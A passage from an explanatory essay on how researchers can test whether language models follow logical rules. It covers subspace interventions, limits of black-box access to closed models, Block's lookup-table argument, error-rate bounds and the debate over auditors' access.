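Another risk of training a subspace to preserve or change an answer is that the search may find a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens when researchers copy part of a hidden state from one prompt to another.

In the earlier model, whose later layers use only the second of two numbers, prompt A produces the state (4, 0) and prompt B produces (0, 0). Copying the whole state from A to B changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same. But copying only the part that lies along the diagonal, where both numbers are equal, turns B's state into (2, 2). The second number is now 2, a value neither prompt produced, and this may change the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the second number a dormant direction.

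Part of a hidden state can appear to matter more than the whole. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found this in a small Qwen model that judged film reviews. Copying one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. Most such excesses disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead of rewarding it for a larger effect.

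This is less of a concern for the logical subspace, because its training rewards agreement with the unaltered model and the removal test reuses the subspace without training it to cause damage. But keeping only one or two directions puts the later layers in a very unusual condition, and they may rely on those directions more than usual. The ranks are also only upper bounds, since the search might have missed a smaller subspace. In some of Qwen's earlier layers, the search stalled until the researchers fixed certain directions in advance, so a failed search doesn't rule out a subspace of that rank.

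### Whether the findings conflict

The validity and plausibility directions suggest that models mix logic with belief, while the logical subspace suggests that they can keep logic separate from factual knowledge. These findings are compatible because two directions can overlap enough to cause bias while a correction can still separate them. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, a direction of length 1 has a component of length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 perpendicular to the other.

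The studies also tested knowledge differently. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models whether a statement was true. Kean and Boix-Adsera's factual questions asked the model to choose between two options, so the answer 2 meant "the second option", not "false". Removing a direction that represents agreement with a claim could therefore impair judgments of validity without harming performance on these factual questions.

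Another of their tasks, a version of PrOntoQA, did ask whether a statement was true, and its problems can take several steps. Performance fell both when they removed the subspace and when they kept only the subspace. The drop from removing it could mean that longer deductions use the same mechanism as one-step arguments, or that judgments of truth and validity share a direction. The drop from keeping only the subspace shows that it is enough for one-step arguments but not for longer deductions.

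Belief was also unlikely to interfere in their arguments, because nobody has strong expectations about whether a particular desk is pink. A model could use the same subspace for conclusions about dogs and cats and still be biased if plausibility affects the information that reaches that subspace.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a circuit of this kind in GPT-2 Medium. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the answer is C. Some attention heads detect that B occurs twice, another suppresses B, and others carry the remaining information to the end of the prompt. These heads were sufficient and necessary for the task when the terms were letters. They were still necessary when the terms were real words, but heads that carry world knowledge also contributed. Suppressing a repeated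 term is a narrow procedure, though, and well short of a general command of logic.

A more direct comparison would remove the logical subspace while a model judges whether the syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues are valid, and again while it judges whether their conclusions are true. If only the validity judgments failed, that would support separate machinery. If both failed, the subspace would look more like a representation of agreement. The comparison should also include larger models and models that write out their reasoning, since Kean and Boix-Adsera tested only two open models, with 8 and 12 billion weights, and only on direct answers.

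## What can be concluded about a model that can only be queried

Outside researchers can't remove a subspace from the strongest models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies don't release the weights. They can only send text and get text back, which is called black-box access. Many tests need only this access, but researchers have to be careful about what they conclude from the results.

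### Levels of access

| Access to | What a tester can do | Tests this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Change the prompt and compare the outputs | Self-contained problems, invented names, conflicting rules, withheld facts, reversed questions |
| Token probabilities | See how strongly the model favoured each possible next token | Telling a general preference for "yes" from an inability to judge validity |
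| Full written reasoning | Read the steps and, if the developer allows it, cut or corrupt them | Finding invalid steps, measuring whether the answer depends on them |
| Weights | Record and change hidden states, fine-tune the model | Probes, interventions, planting a false memory |
| Training data | Search it, or estimate which documents influenced an answer | Checking whether an item is new, tracing where a skill came from |

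A developer can grant one kind of access without the others. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models but not their training data, while the makers of OLMo release both.

### What the leading developers expose

As of late 2026, none of the three companies shows the raw reasoning of its leading models. OpenAI provides a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a different model writes the summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an optional summary and an encrypted record of the reasoning that users can send back to the model but can't read.

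| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Summary | On request | On request | On request |
| Least reasoning a user can set | Low; "none" causes an error | Low; "disabled" causes an error | Low |

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return summaries. Arcuschin and colleagues could therefore look for invalid steps in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss still gives full access to its reasoning, as a user points out in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's forum.

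Token probabilities are also hard to get. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning off. A tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 repeats, an observed rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The count also measures how likely each answer is after reasoning, so it can't show how likely each was beforehand.

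### What each limit costs

A tester who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't confirm that an item is new to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, which helps the tester choose documents written later, but a new document may repeat old facts. A problem that a program assembles at random is almost certainly new as a whole, but the training data may have included its template. The difficulty is greatest for two-step factual questions, because the tester can't apply Yang and colleagues' filter.

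**Hidden tool use.** GPT-6 Astra can search the web and run code when a request allows it. A short forward-chaining program solves every SimpleLogic problem, so a perfect score with code available would show that the model can translate rules into a program, not that the network can carry out the deduction. A tester who allows no tools still has to trust the developer that none ran. A different model may also answer some requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an option that passes some refused requests to an older Claude model, and a tester who turns it on may score two models as one.

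A model may change during a study without the tester knowing. OpenAI offers snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model, but the only one it lists for GPT-6 Astra has the same name as the model and no date, so a tester has to trust that it stays the same. Services do change unexpectedly. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a respondent confirmed that one type of summary had started coming back empty on three models. If a tester runs the familiar names in March and the invented names in April, an update could cause the whole difference in results. Running both versions of each question together avoids this, and repeating a fixed set of items at the start and end of the study may reveal a change.

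Outsiders cannot edit or fully see some models' reasoning. Fable 5.2 rejects requests in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer. By default, it also returns an error if the user edits an earlier message and sends back the reasoning that followed it. GPT-6.2 Astra drops the reasoning instead. OpenAI describes such removals as a safeguard against distillation. These restrictions prevent outside testers from running the experiments of Ye and colleagues, who corrupted individual reasoning steps, and of Wang and colleagues, who inserted misleading sentences.

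A tester also can't get a clean score for a model's ability without written reasoning just by telling it not to reason. Anthropic found that at medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 still reasons when told to answer without deliberating. Claude models sometimes skip reasoning on simple requests, but if a tester kept only those answers, the model's behaviour would determine the sample. The sample would probably favour easy items, so the score would overstate how well the model answers the rest without written reasoning.

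A summary of a model's reasoning can't reliably show whether the answer rests on the right rule. The summarising model may have tidied up a confused argument or left out a guess that was in the original. Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic warns that several Claude models may refuse, and a model that complies writes a new account that may be unfaithful to the original reasoning.

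### The lookup-table machine

Suppose a tester had none of these problems and could record every answer a model would ever give. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even this would not establish intelligence. He was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block describes a machine that converses by looking up its replies. There are only finitely many conversations that a person could type in an hour, and programmers record all those in which one side always replies sensibly. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

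Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply. Two systems could therefore behave identically in all possible circumstances even though only one is intelligent. Similarly, a large enough table of logic problems and their answers would pass every test that only changes the prompt, including tests with invented names or altered premises, without applying a rule.

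Block considers the objection that the machine is too big to exist. By one estimate, there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence is has to hold in every logically possible case, so a machine that could never be built still refutes it. Block also suggests that a smaller machine with clever tricks might do as well as most people, but admits that such tricks only postpone the rapid growth in size.

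*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the argument. It holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

For testing a real model, the dispute over definitions matters less than the size of the table. A tester wants to know what a network with limited storage is probably doing, and logical possibility doesn't make a mechanism probable. Take problems with 30 adjectives and 20 rules, each rule with two conditions and a different adjective as its conclusion. The number of possible rules is

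(30 × 29 / 2) × 28 = 12,180

and there are about 2 × 10⁶³ ways to choose 20 of them. Many of these sets differ only in which adjective plays which part, but at least 8 × 10³⁰ would remain after merging those. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At one bit per problem, a table that filled the entire network would cover fewer than one problem in 10¹⁷.

A model that reliably solves random problems of this kind can't be looking up whole answers. It could still be using a shortcut, such as counting the rules, which takes almost no storage. Evidence against shortcuts has to come from systematic generalisation, where the model keeps succeeding when the tester changes the depth, the premises, the names and the way of generating problems. A shortcut that works after one change often fails after the next. A sceptic would need either a growing collection of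 shortcuts to explain success on all of them, or a single shortcut that works much like the rules.

The storage argument is also useless for small sets of problems, such as the 24 valid forms of syllogism.

Block's position leaves more room for behavioural evidence than it may seem to. Block imagines Martians who act like people but process information differently, and calls it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He disqualifies the table because it uses one particular kind of process. Similarly, queries can give a tester good reason to reject recall and the known shortcuts as explanations, but the tester needs the weights to find out whether the model works forwards from the facts or backwards from the query.

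### Putting a bound on the error rate

Suppose a model answers n independent items without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound with 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 items without a mistake, the upper bound on the error rate, p, is 0.99 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same figure. A single mistake in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and about 3,000 items without a mistake would lower it to 0.1 per cent. On true-or-false items, an error rate of 1 per cent is compatible with guessing on 2 per cent of them.

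The calculation assumes that the items are independent. If the 300 items are ten variants of each of 30 templates, and the model passes or fails all ten variants of a template together, then the tester has only 30 independent observations and the bound becomes 9.5 per cent.

A perfect score on the 300 problems bounds the error rate at about 1 per cent, but only for problems drawn in the same way. If 20 of the 300 had depth 6, the bound for depth 6 is about 14 per cent. The score gives no bound for depth 7, for problems in legal English or for problems from a different generator.

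Suppose the tester draws 300 problems from a second generator and the model gets 246 right, an accuracy of 82 per cent with an interval of roughly 78 to 86. The first bound is still correct, but "the model solves problems of this kind" is no longer a fair summary. Something made the first generator's problems easier, possibly a shortcut, and the tester should compare the errors by depth and number of rules to find out what.

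If the model instead gets all 300 right again, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that both error rates are at most 1.2 per cent. Each bound is set at 97.5 per cent confidence, which makes it slightly looser than a single 95 per cent bound. The same limit covers any mixture of the two kinds of problem. The second score also excludes shortcuts that work on only one kind, which matters more than the exact size of the bound. The two scores don't guarantee accuracy on problems from a third generator, and the BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained on two kinds of problem did fail on a variant.

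That BERT model was trained on tens of thousands of problems from the same generators that produced its test. A closed model that has never seen problems from a tester's generator has had less chance to learn the generator's quirks, so success on the first try is better evidence that its answers rest on the stated rules. Testers therefore have a good reason to keep their generators private, since RuleTaker and other public datasets may be in the model's training data.

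### What more access would add

A tester who had the training data could do more than look for copies of the test items. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights and 2.5 billion tokens of their pretraining text. They estimated how much each document influenced the models' output on three simple kinds of mathematical problem and on factual questions.

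The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. In mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same kind. The most influential documents often demonstrated a method, for example with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to these problems resembles a general strategy learned from similar reasoning, not retrieval.

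Querying a model can't provide this evidence, because a model that recalled its answers and one that calculated them might give the same output. But 2.5 billion tokens is a small sample of what such models are trained on, so an influential document containing an answer could be missing from it. The scores are also estimates of influence, not results from retraining the models without the documents. They indicate where a skill came from but don't show how the network carries it out.

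Later researchers changed the training data and measured the effect. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training networks on particular kinds of algorithm-generated sequences greatly improved particular reasoning abilities, and looks for where in the network the useful structure is. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on similar abstract data before language, code or mathematics, and this improved the results in several domains. Abstract sequences contain no facts about the world, so the improvement did not come from stored facts. These results show that models can learn reusable procedures from such data, but not that a particular commercial model learned its logic that way.

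Researchers disagree somewhat over how much access outside auditors should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, lets auditors choose their own inputs, and works on any type of model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors also need access to the weights and internal activity, and to information about how the developer built the system, including its data and internal test results.

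The two positions are compatible, but Casper and colleagues have the stronger case for questions about reasoning. Random items are a poor way to find rare failures, as the error bound shows. An auditor with the weights can search directly for inputs that make the model ignore a rule, and can also use probes and interventions. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors work without leaking the model. A developer worried about distillation could let auditors corrupt the written reasoning on the developer's own computers and take away only the scores.

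### A verdict on an imagined model

This example uses invented results for a closed model. The developer returns answers and summaries, doesn't let users switch off reasoning and doesn't disclose the training data. A tester allows no tools, mixes all the tests together over three days, and repeats 50 fixed items on the first and last day without finding a change.

| Test | Result | Claim it supports |
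|---|---|---|
| 300 problems from a private generator, 50 at each depth from 1 to 6 | 300 right | The error rate on such problems is below 1 per cent overall, but the bound at any single depth is 5.8 per cent |
| 300 problems from a second private generator | 297 right | The error rate there is below about 2.6 per cent, and no shortcut specific to the first generator explains the scores |
| 150 pairs of problems that differ in one premise and have opposite answers | Both right in 148 pairs | The stated premise affects the answer |
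| 200 questions, each with familiar and with invented names | 0.5 points lower with invented names (interval −2.7 to +1.7) | Familiar names give little or no help |
| 200 problems whose rules contradict common knowledge, and 200 equally hard ones whose rules agree with it | 188 and 198 right | Prior belief sometimes overrides the rules |
| 200 two-step factual questions, with both facts known and none stated | 170 right | The model can answer most such questions, perhaps by recalling whole answers |
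| Summaries of the reasoning on the first 300 problems | 285 mention the rules needed | None about what produced the answers |

The premise pairs provide the most direct evidence that the answers rest on the stated rules. The tester can't change the model's hidden states but can still run an experiment by changing its input. If only the premise differs within each pair and the answer switches in 148 of 150 pairs, changing the premise caused those switches. This doesn't show how the network got from the premise to the answer.

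The conflicting rules cost the model 5 points, with an interval of about 1.4 to 8.6. So the premises don't always prevail, and a verdict that left this out would be misleading. A fair one might read:

Over three days, with reasoning on and no tools allowed, this system solved if-then problems of up to six rounds. Its error rate was below 1 per cent on problems from one generator and 2.6 per cent on problems from another. Its answers depended on the stated premises and hardly at all on whether the names were familiar. It made more mistakes when the rules contradicted common knowledge. Neither stored answers nor the shortcuts we tested for can explain these results. We don't know what steps the network takes or whether its written reasoning is faithful.

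The wording "this system" is deliberate, because the tester can't separate the network from anything else the developer runs behind the interface. The tester should not write that the model "reasons by forward chaining", because that would require evidence from its hidden states, or that it "can deduce without writing steps", because reasoning was switched on throughout. The 170 two-step answers also don't justify writing that "it combines facts from memory". A new set of questions that pair a remembered fact with a rule about an invented property, like Talmor and colleagues' toucan example, could support that claim without more access to the system.
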